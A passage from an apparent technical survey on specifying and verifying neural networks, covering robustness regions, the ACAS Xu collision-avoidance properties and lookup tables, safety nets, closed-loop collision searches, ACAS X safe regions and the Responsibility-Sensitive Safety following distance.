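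*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares many networks by "effective robustness", the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a network's accuracy on unshifted data would predict. Robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, was largely uncorrelated with robustness to natural ones. The one exception was that, among networks trained on norm balls, those that resisted attacks better also gave more consistent answers across similar video frames. This is plausible because neighbouring frames often differ only slightly.

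*RobustBench* reports that networks robust on CIFAR-10 remain robust on related datasets, including one with artificial corruptions. Researchers sometimes cite this as evidence of transfer, but it shows only that the networks also resist small attacks on new pictures, not that they label those pictures correctly more often than ordinary networks would.

The competition's traffic-sign networks illustrate how large natural shifts can be. One of them, trained on German signs, labels 96% of German test images correctly, but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the test includes only sign types also found in the German set. The signs look different in each country, and the cameras and streets presumably differ too, but a norm ball around a German photograph contains none of these differences.

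Attackers outside the laboratory don't have to keep their changes within the ball's radius. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by much more than 8/255 and leaves the others alone, so a proof for the L-infinity ball of that radius doesn't cover the resulting image. The ball fits an attacker who can alter the image file itself and needs the alteration to go unnoticed. That threat is real for some systems, such as online image filters, but less obvious for a car.

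### The case for the ball

Defenders of the norm ball can accept most of this and still point out that a ball is an exact worst-case test, whereas "natural variation" has no agreed definition. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* similarly contrasts the adversarial problem, which researchers can write down in full, with robustness to shifts in general, which remains more abstract.

Researchers can also measure the radius instead of deciding in advance what radius is acceptable. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) defines the local robustness radius, in effect the distance from an input at which the network's answer first fails, and calls it "a quantitative measure of model stability". A verifier finds it by binary search, trying a smaller radius after each counterexample and a larger one after each proof. Since a small ball lies inside a larger one, any combination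 of neuron states ruled out for the larger ball is also ruled out for the smaller, so the verifier can reuse that work.

This defence is convincing for small balls. If changing every colour value by at most one level changes the network's label from horse to truck, the network is clearly at fault. Such a counterexample is strong evidence against the network, as a breach of any other necessary condition would be. At larger radii, counterexamples and proofs are both weaker evidence, because a counterexample may no longer show a horse, and a proof may guarantee that the network mislabels such a picture.

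Most researchers don't present the norm ball as a full specification of what a classifier should do, but others can mistake "verified robust" for "verified safe". A claim of verified robustness is incomplete without the norm, the radius and the reference inputs, which let a reader see how little of the task the proof covers.

### Regions that follow a physical change

One way to improve on the ball is to describe a change in the world and work out which images it can produce. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for camera motion. It starts from a point cloud, a dense three-dimensional map of a room, and calculates what a camera would see from each position within a small range. It records the lowest and highest value each pixel takes, and the classifier must give the same label to every image within those limits.

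The radius is now in metres or degrees, so an engineer can compare it with how much a robot's camera shakes. The proof assumes that the map is accurate and that the light and the objects stay as they were. It covers motion along or around only one axis at a time. Because the limits are set separately for each pixel, the region includes images that no camera position would produce, and a verifier may report one of these as a counterexample. A moving robot also exceeds the benchmark's tiny ranges immediately.

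Many changes have no known formula. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, observes that norm-bounded changes don't capture natural variation such as snow, and instead uses models of that variation learned from data. The competition's distribution-shift benchmark applies the same idea to generated slanted digits. It defines the ball over the numbers that control the generator network instead of over the pixels.

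The region now follows a real change, but its accuracy depends on another trained network, the generator. The proof covers a real slanted digit only if the generator can produce it, and the required label is right only if every image the generator produces still shows the same digit. The generator can therefore reintroduce both of the earlier errors. Someone must still choose a radius, and a distance between control numbers has no unit that an engineer could measure.

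### Global robustness

Another approach drops the reference inputs. A network is globally robust if any two similar inputs, anywhere in its input range, get similar outputs. In the definition that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use, the user supplies an input range Ω, an input distance ε and an output tolerance δ:

for all x and x′ in Ω, if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

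Requiring identical labels would be too strict here (see the first section), and Boetius and Leue describe two alternatives. The first is the tolerance δ, which lets the scores change gradually. It suits controllers such as adaptive cruise control, whose commands should not jump when the traffic barely changes. It is weaker for a classifier, because a small change in the scores can still change which label scores highest.

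The second way is to add an extra label that means "not robust here". Two similar inputs must then get the same label unless the network gives at least one of them the extra label. This assumes that the rest of the system can handle the extra label. It also needs a limit on how often the network may use that label, since a network that gives it to every input satisfies the property.

Global robustness is harder to prove because the verifier has to consider two runs of the network at once and has no fixed input to start from. In 2017, Reluplex could do it only for small networks. Fukuda and colleagues' tool tracks the difference between each neuron's values in the two runs. When its bounds are too loose, it picks a neuron and handles positive and negative differences as separate cases. On 817 problems, including ACAS Xu, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, it solved more than methods that split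 on the neurons of each run individually. It is still approximate, so it can fail to prove a property that is true.

Global robustness covers every input in the range, but it constrains only how fast the output changes. The braking network from the first section, f(x) = max(0, 1 − x/50), passes easily because braking commands for distances within a metre of each other differ by at most 0.02. Yet it brakes too late on a motorway, and a network that never brakes would pass even with a tolerance of zero.

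## How were the ACAS Xu properties written, and does the lookup table satisfy them?

The ACAS Xu networks are the field's standard test case. Unlike image classifiers, they have a reference answer, the lookup table they imitate. Researchers could check the networks against that table, but most have instead checked ten rules that a group of verification researchers and network designers wrote in 2017. In 2026, another group encoded the full tables and reported that four of the ten rules fail on at least one of them. Most of this conflict between the rules and the tables disappears on closer inspection.

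### From costs to a table

The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu uses seven inputs, which describe an encounter between its own aircraft (the ownship) and another (the intruder).

| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder from the ownship's heading, positive to the left | radians |
| ψ | Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (0 is the same, ±π the opposite) | radians |
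| v_own | Speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | |

The system issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or right (3 degrees per second).

The designers did not write rules for choosing between them. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost and leads to various next states with given probabilities. They supplied a model of how aircraft move and a list of costs. In the ACAS X family, according to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*, a near mid-air collision carries a large penalty and issuing an advisory a small one. Dynamic programming then works out the long-run cost Q of each advisory a in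 each state s:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + the average, over possible next states s′, of the lowest Q(s′, a′).

Here c is the immediate cost, and a′ ranges over the advisories available one step later. The table stores Q, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest value. (Some papers reverse the sign and pick the highest.)

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. If waiting adds a 2% chance of a near collision that a turn now would prevent, waiting adds an average penalty of 20 points, so the best advisory is a turn. If the designers had set the advisory penalty at 30, the best choice in the same encounter would be clear of conflict. The table therefore reflects human judgments about how many needless alerts are acceptable for a given gain in safety.

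*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes an extra penalty meant to stop the system from ending an alert too early. The penalty applies to clear of conflict when the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both flew straight on. Simulations still showed many "split" alerts, in which a premature clear of conflict interrupts a series of turns, so the designers changed the lookup table's values.

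### From the table to 45 networks

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers removed entries where neighbouring values changed smoothly, which left 120 million states with five scores each. That still needed over 2 gigabytes, while older avionics had perhaps 120 megabytes available.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained one network to reproduce the table's scores. Ordinary training made the scores accurate but often changed which advisory scored best, because the top two scores are often close. They therefore penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another look better. With this change, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, up from 72–74%.

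That network was 50 times slower than the table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Each small network takes the other five inputs and returns five scores.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.451 per 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. That difference is too small to mean much, but in an earlier trial the single large network did clearly better than its table, with 1.27 against 1.55. Julian and colleagues attribute the network's advantage to its smoothness. The table has to use the nearest stored state, so its advice jumps as an encounter moves from one grid point to the next.

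### Two ways to use the table as a specification

An engineer can require the network to rank the same advisory first as the table does in every stored state. This requirement needs no further judgment about good advice and leaves few gaps. However, it carries over any mistake in the table, and it forbids the network from departing from the table even where the network does better.

The alternative is to write general rules that the table supposedly satisfies, such as "don't turn for a distant intruder", and prove that the network satisfies them. A pilot can read such a rule and object to it, and a verifier can also check it between grid points. But whoever writes the rule may be wrong about the table.

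*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used general rules as its properties. Two of its five authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had helped to make the networks. The paper plots the advisories for a head-on encounter, which form solid regions of left turns, right turns and clear of conflict. A plot shows only sampled points, so the researchers wanted proof that no stray advisories lie between those points. Their properties rule out needless turns, inconsistent advice within a region, and strong turns at high values of τ.

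### The ten properties

The table below gives all ten properties, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. The fourth column is also part of each property, because it fixes the previous advisory and τ.

| No. | Encounters covered | Required | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | All 45 | Proved on 41, timeout on 4 |
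| 2 | As in 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | The 36 with a previous turn | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 |
| 3 | ρ 1,500–1,800; θ within ±0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | Clear of conflict is not the best advisory | 42 | Proved |
| 4 | ρ and θ as in 3; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int 700–800 | As in 3 | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | ρ 250–400; θ 0.2 to 0.4; ψ from −π to −π + 0.005; v_own 100–400; v_int 0–400 | Strong right | Previously clear, τ = 0 | Proved |
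| 6 | ρ 12,000–62,000; θ beyond ±0.7; ψ as in 5; all speeds | Clear of conflict | Previously clear, τ = 0 | Proved |
| 7 | All distances, angles and speeds | No strong turn | Previously clear, τ = 100 | Timeout |
| 8 | All distances; θ from −π to −0.75π; ψ within ±0.1; both speeds 600–1,200 | Clear of conflict or weak left | Previously weak left, τ = 100 | Counterexample |
| 9 | ρ 2,000–7,000; θ −0.4 to −0.14; ψ from −π to −π + 0.01; v_own 100–150; v_int 0–150 | Strong left | Previously weak right, τ = 5 | Proved |
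| 10 | ρ 36,000–60,760; θ 0.7 to π; ψ as in 9; v_own 900–1,200; v_int 600–1,200 | Clear of conflict | Previously strong left, τ = 20 | Proved |

Whoever wrote Properties 1 and 2 probably picked some of the limits as round numbers on the network's scaled inputs and then converted them back. Before training, Julian and colleagues shifted and scaled every input to have a mean of zero and a range of one. Ownship speeds run from 100 to 1,200 and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. If the mean is the midpoint of each range, the ownship limit of 1,145 becomes 0.45 and the intruder limit of 60 becomes −0.45. Converting from scaled inputs would also explain the distance limit of 55,947.691 feet. Nothing suggests that these limits matter to a pilot.

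Properties 3 and 5 sound like safety rules, but they cover encounters in which it is too late to stay safely apart. In Property 3, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so even from 1,800 feet they meet in under a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, count a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter in Property 3 will become one whatever the network advises. Every encounter in Property 5, at 250 to 400 feet and τ = 0, already is one. Proofs of these properties show that the network's advice is orderly, but they don't show that it keeps aircraft apart. (Bak and Tran simulated the networks steering an aircraft over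 time and found collisions even with perfect sensors.)

### Two failures and two responses

Property 2 requires that a network never rank "clear of conflict" last when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of 36 networks, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

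The designers' extra penalty on clear of conflict is a likely source of this bias. If an intruder hovers 56,000 feet straight ahead of an ownship flying at 1,145 feet per second after a turn advisory, the ownship would reach it in 49 seconds, so the penalty applies. At such distances, clear of conflict normally scores close to zero, and the penalty worsens its score by about 15 points, which can easily make it the worst-scoring advisory. Property 2 covers exactly the 36 networks with a previous turn advisory, where the penalty can apply. If the penalty does put clear of conflict last, a network that copied the table perfectly would violate Property 2, and the property is too strict.

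Property 8 also failed. Katz and colleagues compared the counterexample with the lookup table and found that the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network, whereas the other failure had led to a new rule of thumb. In both cases, people needed information beyond the property itself to decide how to respond.

The annual verification competition still uses Property 2. It runs four properties on all 45 networks, and these must be Properties 1 to 4, because the others concern one network each. The competition therefore ignores some of the original exclusions. Katz and colleagues did not test Properties 3 and 4 on the three networks used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds of vertical separation remain. Clear of conflict may be good advice there, but a tool that finds an input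 producing it now scores points for a counterexample.

### Putting the tables to the test

For nine years, researchers used the ACAS Xu properties mainly to test neural networks. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested the properties on the lookup tables instead. Their five tables, one for each previous advisory, have about 90 million states each.

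A binary decision diagram represents a yes-or-no function as a graph in which each node tests one bit of the input and identical parts are stored only once. Boniol and colleagues encoded each state in 30 bits and built a diagram for each advisory, covering exactly the states in which that advisory is best. To check a property, they combined three conditions: the state satisfies the precondition, the table gives a certain advisory there, and that advisory violates the postcondition. Any state that meets all three is a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds. The method does not approximate the stored advisories.

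They also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, one for each previous advisory. The networks matched the tables on 92–99% of the clear-of-conflict states but only 57–70% of the states that need a turn. An overall accuracy figure can hide this weakness because most states in the table are clear of conflict.

Four properties failed on at least one table:

| Property | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
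|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 5 | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| 7 | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |

The columns show the previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues checked Property 8 only on the weak-left table, where it held, and the other five properties held on all tables. They conclude that several properties previously verified on networks do not hold on the tables that the networks are supposed to imitate.

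### How much of the conflict is real?

Properties 5 and 7 do not support that conclusion. Katz and colleagues wrote both for an aircraft whose previous advisory was clear of conflict, and both hold on the table for that advisory. They fail only when extended to aircraft that are already turning. Requiring a strong right turn may be sensible for an aircraft flying straight, but an aircraft already turning right may need something else.

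The two results also show that Boniol and colleagues kept different values of τ apart, as the properties require. Property 5 requires a strong turn in some encounters and Property 7 forbids strong turns in all of them, so both can hold on the same table only if they apply at different values of τ.

No one had verified all four properties on the networks either. In 2017, Property 2 failed on nearly every network, and the check of Property 7 timed out. Only Properties 1 and 5 were proved, and the table for which Property 5 was written satisfies it. So only Property 1 could be one that the networks satisfy and the table violates.

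Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, however, and the diagrams store only the best advisory. Boniol and colleagues don't explain how they expressed the two properties without scores. The identical results suggest that they used one condition for both, perhaps that the advisory must be clear of conflict. That condition would be much stricter than either original property. For example, if the best advisory is weak left and clear of conflict comes second, Property 2 holds but the stricter condition fails.

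They say that every counterexample is a genuine violation in the original tables, which store the scores. That is correct if they looked up the scores, but if they looked up only the best advisory, they confirmed only that the substitute condition fails. Publishing the five scores for each counterexample would settle this.

Even then, the limit in Property 1 might not carry over to these tables. Scores in the prototype table had a standard deviation of about 18, so a limit of 1,500 was extremely loose if the networks used the same scale. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes tables with costs of up to 15,000, in which the clear-of-conflict penalty alone is 4,000. On that scale, 1,500 would be a tight limit that nobody had chosen deliberately.

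The tables seem to be a different version. The prototype had 120 million states for all five previous advisories, or 24 million for each. Boniol and colleagues' tables have almost four times as many, with ten values of τ instead of nine. The team describes them as the certified tables used in operation, whereas the networks approximate an early prototype. Some of the poor match on turn states may therefore reflect later changes to the table, and a failure on the new table doesn't show that the prototype's table failed too.

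The match rates may also be flawed because each of the five networks was trained for one value of τ, but each table covers ten. Boniol and colleagues say they compared the networks with all states in each set and do not mention restricting τ. Without a restriction, about nine-tenths of the grid would lie outside the range for which each network was trained. The effect might be modest, since they also found that τ has little influence on the advisory. The match rates also can't be fairly compared with the 90–94% that Julian, Lopez and colleagues reported, because they tested a single large network against its own training table. The finding that networks do worst where turns are needed is plausible, because those regions have the most complicated borders. The comparison that produced the 57–70% figure needs to be rerun with the matching table and τ before anyone relies on the result.

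### Properties that hold because nothing is there

A property can also be vacuously true of a table. The property covers a continuous region, but the table contains only separate grid points. If none of them lies inside the region, the check finds no counterexample and reports success.

The lookup table could satisfy Property 3 trivially, because the property covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. Suppose the table has entries at 1,000 and 2,000 feet and none in between. Property 3 then holds whatever the table contains. But an aircraft at 1,600 feet still gets advice, because the system rounds to the entry at 2,000 feet. If that entry were "clear of conflict", the aircraft would receive the advice that the property forbids.

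Boniol and colleagues' tables have 41 distances, but the published description doesn't list them. If they were evenly spaced from 0 to 60,760 feet, one would fall at 1,519 feet, just inside the band. Even spacing is unlikely, though, because the prototype's designers removed points where values changed smoothly. It is therefore unclear whether the results for Properties 3 and 4 mean anything.

A counterexample is a grid point inside a property's region, and all five tables have the same grid. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each have a counterexample in at least one table, so none of them holds vacuously on the remaining tables. Property 5 covers a range of headings only 0.005 radians wide, so its failures also show that the grid has a heading in that range. Properties 6, 9 and 10 include the same headings and have fairly wide limits on distance and direction, so their regions almost certainly contain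 grid points too. Property 8 has wide limits on everything except the intruder's heading, which must be nearly parallel to the ownship's, and a grid would normally include parallel flight.

A better check would test every stored state to which the system can round an input from the region, rather than just the stored states inside the region. There is always at least one state that inputs round to, and these rounded states determine the advice that aircraft receive.

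### Where does the requirement lie?

As far as the published results show, Properties 3 to 10 hold on the tables for which they were written, though there is some doubt about 3 and 4. The results for 1 and 2 are unclear. Boniol and colleagues still raise a fair question about whether the table or the rule is the ground truth when the two disagree.

The history of ACAS Xu suggests that neither the lookup table nor the ten properties are the final standard for correct behaviour. The designers changed the table when simulations showed too many split alerts, so they were judging it by what happened to the aircraft. Katz and colleagues set aside Property 2 when it clashed with behaviour judged acceptable. In Jackson's terms, the requirement is that aircraft stay apart without constant needless alerts. The table is one specification derived from that requirement, using the designers' costs and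 their model of how aircraft move. The ten properties partly describe what people expected that specification to contain.

A disagreement therefore cannot show by itself whether the property or the table is wrong, but it gives an expert a specific encounter to examine. In the failures of Property 7, for example, the table follows a weak turn with a strong one even when vertical separation is large. This could be a flaw in the table or a sensible way to finish a manoeuvre. A designer could replay those encounters to find out, then correct the table or write down when the rule applies.

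### Safety nets

For certification, a manufacturer can avoid that debate by accepting the lookup table as the authority, especially if regulators already recognise it. But networks do not match the table everywhere, so Damour and colleagues keep the network and add a "safety net", a small extract of the table for the places where the network may be wrong.

Their method divides the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. With three inputs, a box has eight corners. The advisories at the corners are the ones that the network may give anywhere inside:

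advisories of the network in the box ⊆ advisories of the table at its corners.

If the advisory is strong left at all eight corners, the network must give strong left throughout the box. If it is strong left at some corners and clear of conflict at the others, the network may give either, but not weak left. This allows some freedom near the borders between advisories, where the choice of grid point is somewhat arbitrary anyway.

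A fast verifier, DeepPoly, first tries to prove the condition for each box. Its bounds are approximate, so it can confirm a match but not rule one out. Slower, exact tools then check the undecided boxes. Any box still without a proof goes on a list with the table's entries for it. In flight, a small program finds the box that contains the current encounter. If that box is on the list, the system uses the table's entries; otherwise, it runs the network.

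The full input space has nearly 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues tested a slice of 304,000, with τ = 0 and speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, and the exact tools took between 48 and 63 hours. For networks of the kind used in *Reluplex*, the list of failed boxes was 974 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,000 boxes, or 13% of the slice. Two networks they trained themselves failed on far fewer boxes. They justify the fixed speeds as the worst case "most of the time", so a complete safety net would also have to cover other speeds.

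Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built complete safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for horizontal and one for vertical advice. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the table entries that the networks got wrong. On average, the horizontal networks were right on 99.65% of points and the vertical ones on 97.77%. Including both networks and stored entries, the horizontal system took up 4.8 megabytes and the vertical system 223 megabytes, almost all of it stored entries. These sizes are a poor guide to the size of a real product, because a horizontal system covering the full operating range would have over 20,000 times as many states in each part of the table.

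Christensen and colleagues' guarantee covers only grid points, whereas Damour and colleagues' proofs cover everything inside a box. Christensen and colleagues therefore round each encounter to the nearest grid point before using the network, so that it receives only inputs that have been checked. Rounding also removes the smoothness that Julian and colleagues credited with preventing some near collisions. The Christensen and Damour designs both guarantee agreement with the table, including in any encounter where the table's advice is bad.

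A network may not be needed if the goal is exact agreement with the lookup table. Boniol and colleagues' diagrams reduce each 944-megabyte table to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes and reproduce every stored advisory, so they need no safety net. But they omit the scores, which ACAS Xu uses to combine the advice for several intruders and to average over possible positions when its sensors are uncertain. For now, the diagrams can replace the table only for a single intruder whose position the system treats as known.

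## What can physics supply as a specification, and what does it leave out?

The ten ACAS Xu properties describe sensible advice in particular encounters, but none of them mentions the outcome that the system exists to prevent. The laws of motion give engineers a way to state it. They name the harmful states, write equations for how the vehicle and its surroundings move, and require that the vehicle never enters a harmful state while the network steers it:

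for all starting states s(0) and all later times t, s(t) is not in H.

Here s(t) is the state at time t, and H is the set of harmful states. This is a closed-loop property because each output of the network changes the state, and the new state becomes the next input. One minute of flight takes 60 runs of a network that gives advice every second. Most verifiers analyze one run, or at most two, so researchers need a way to break down a whole flight or drive into questions about single runs.

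### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran checked a property of this kind on the 45 original ACAS Xu networks. Their H is the set of near mid-air collisions (under 500 feet apart horizontally, with τ = 0). Encounters begin outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. They assume perfect sensors, an ownship that obeys every advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, so sensor or pilot error could not explain a collision.

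Each aircraft moves according to x′ = v cos φ and y′ = v sin φ, where v is its speed and φ its heading. An advisory fixes the ownship's turn rate for one second, so the equations have an exact solution over that second, and a program can run them in reverse.

1. Take a small set of colliding states, together with the advisory that the ownship was following.
2. Compute where both aircraft must have been one second earlier.
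3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat with the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to these collisions. If the chain reaches back beyond 60,760 feet, it is a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

Step 3 would involve infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran round them, at first to 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. This divides H into 1,267,200 pieces. A path found this way belongs to the rounded system, so they replay it on the original networks. If it doesn't end in a collision there, they make the rounding finer and search again. They usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute.

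In one of these encounters, the intruder starts 61,462 feet away, behind the ownship and to its left, flying at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. If both had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart. After seven seconds, a network advises a weak right turn. The networks then keep the ownship turning right for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, which takes it into the intruder's path. The trace ends with the aircraft 254 feet apart.

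None of the ten open-loop properties applies at any point in this encounter. The ownship is too slow for Properties 1 to 4, 8 and 10, the intruder's relative heading rules out 5, 6 and 9, and Property 7 applies only at τ = 100. More properties of the same type would not have helped much. One second of weak turning changes the heading by 1.5 degrees, which is harmless when the intruder is over 50,000 feet away. The danger comes from turning this way for 54 seconds in a row, and nobody could write a property forbidding the first second without knowing what the networks would advise in the other 53.

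Another collision, with a slow intruder, does suggest an open-loop property. The advice changes from weak left to strong right shortly before the end, as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that point the input for the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π, although both values represent the same direction. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. An engineer could require the same advice for both values.

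Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the unusual ones. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. In 150 million encounters, every intruder that collided was flying at least 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.

Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. That proof doesn't apply to the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second close 2,200 feet between checks, so they could fly through the 1,000-foot-wide harmful zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states would extend the method to continuous time. The gaps between checks don't affect the counterexamples, since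 their aircraft are in the zone at a moment that the program checked.

A designer of ACAS Xu could reply that the goal was not to prevent every collision. The original evaluation compared the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters, and a system can do well on that measure while causing a few collisions. No system could guarantee avoiding a faster intruder that manoeuvred to hit the ownship. But physics can also identify the encounters in which safe advice exists.

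### Regions where an advisory is safe

The version of ACAS X for large aircraft gives vertical advice, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Its harmful zone is a cylinder around the aircraft receiving the advice, with a radius of 500 feet, that extends 100 feet above and below. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the system's developers and identified the intruder positions for which each advisory keeps the aircraft apart. They didn't try to prove that the system always keeps intruders out of the zone, because no advice can save two aircraft that meet head-on at the same altitude with no room to manoeuvre.

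Suppose the ownship has vertical speed v, and the pilot must climb at speed w or more. The model assumes a vertical acceleration of at least a, normally a quarter of gravity. The lowest path that still obeys the advisory has this height after t seconds:

h(t) = vt + at²/2 until the aircraft reaches speed w, and h(t) = wt − (w − v)²/(2a) after that.

An obedient pilot is always on or above this path. The intruder is therefore safe if, at every moment, it is more than 500 feet to the side of the path or more than 100 feet below it.

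For example, suppose the ownship is flying level and an intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude, with a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second. An ownship that obeys the climb advisory needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the advisory is safe only if the intruder is at least 6,050 feet away when the pilot responds. If the pilot first flies level for five seconds, the intruder must start at least 11,050 feet away.

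Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions). They proved that no near collision occurs if the system gives each advisory only within its safe region. The model assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft, an intruder that holds its course and vertical speed, and an ownship that doesn't turn. They also proved that the safety condition, which must hold at every future moment, is equivalent to a handful of inequalities about the current state. A program can therefore check the advice entry by entry against those inequalities.

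That conversion took a lot of manual work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) has since automated it for motion in two dimensions. Seen from the side, the harmful zone is a rectangle sliding along the path. Its corners trace most of the dangerous region's edge, and its sides form the rest where the path changes direction. A program that followed only the corners would mark some dangerous points as safe.

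### Where the ACAS X tables disagree

The 2015 comparison covered 648 billion table entries. With a pilot who responds after three seconds, 15.2 billion of them (2.3%) were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advisory failed the test although another would have passed. The other 97.7% is not a safety rate, because it includes entries for which no advisory passes.

In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If both continued, the ownship would pass about 1,020 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off immediately, the vertical separation shrinks to 67 feet when they meet. This happened largely because the table's estimate of when the aircraft would meet was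 inaccurate, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

Many counterexamples are less alarming because the model assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, while ACAS X often begins with a mild one and strengthens it only if necessary, to avoid disturbing pilots. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore added a more tolerant test, which accepts an advisory as "safeable" if a later one can still prevent the near collision. Only 32 to 899 million entries failed this test, and some of those may be harmless too, because the test is stricter than safety requires.

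Both ends of that range assume that the pilot starts following the first advisory after five seconds and the second after seven. If the pilot holds the vertical speed while waiting and then accelerates exactly as the model prescribes, 32 million entries fail. If the pilot may accelerate at up to 0.5 g while waiting, and may then exceed the prescribed acceleration by 0.25 g, 899 million fail. The table and the laws of motion are the same in both cases, so the 28-fold difference comes entirely from the assumptions about the pilot.

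The comparison also covers only stored entries. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between their scores, so an advisory can score best at a point between entries without scoring best at any of the entries around it. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification.

The assumption of a straight-flying intruder is easier to relax. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may accelerate vertically at up to c at any time. They prove that the ownship can avoid a near collision from within the safe regions if it can accelerate at a + c. If a and c are both a quarter of gravity, the pilot may have to accelerate at half of gravity, twice what the ACAS X pilot model assumes. In a separate model, the intruder may vary the closing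 speed up to a fixed limit but may not turn back. The proofs show that a winning strategy exists but don't show that pilots would follow it. Cleaveland and colleagues did not compare their regions with the tables, so the disagreements found so far all assume an intruder that flies straight.

### The following distance for cars

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed similar rules for cars under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The best known gives the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the follower accelerates at a for a response time T and only then brakes, at b_min or more. If the follower's speed is v_r and the leader's is v_f, the minimum gap is the follower's total distance minus the leader's:

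d = v_r T + aT²/2 + (v_r + aT)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max).

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The follower takes 1 second to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 31 metres before it brakes and reaches 32 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 128 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 56. The gap must therefore be 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 metres.

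This formula corrects the first section's braking property, which required a command of at least 0.5 within 20 metres at any speed. If a full command means 8 m/s², a command of 0.5 means the 4 m/s² used here. For a stationary obstacle (v_f = 0), the formula extends the range to 159 metres at 30 m/s but only 29 metres at 10 m/s. An engineer who adds the speeds as inputs can write this as an open-loop property: for every pair of speeds, the network must command at least 0.5 whenever the gap is at most d.

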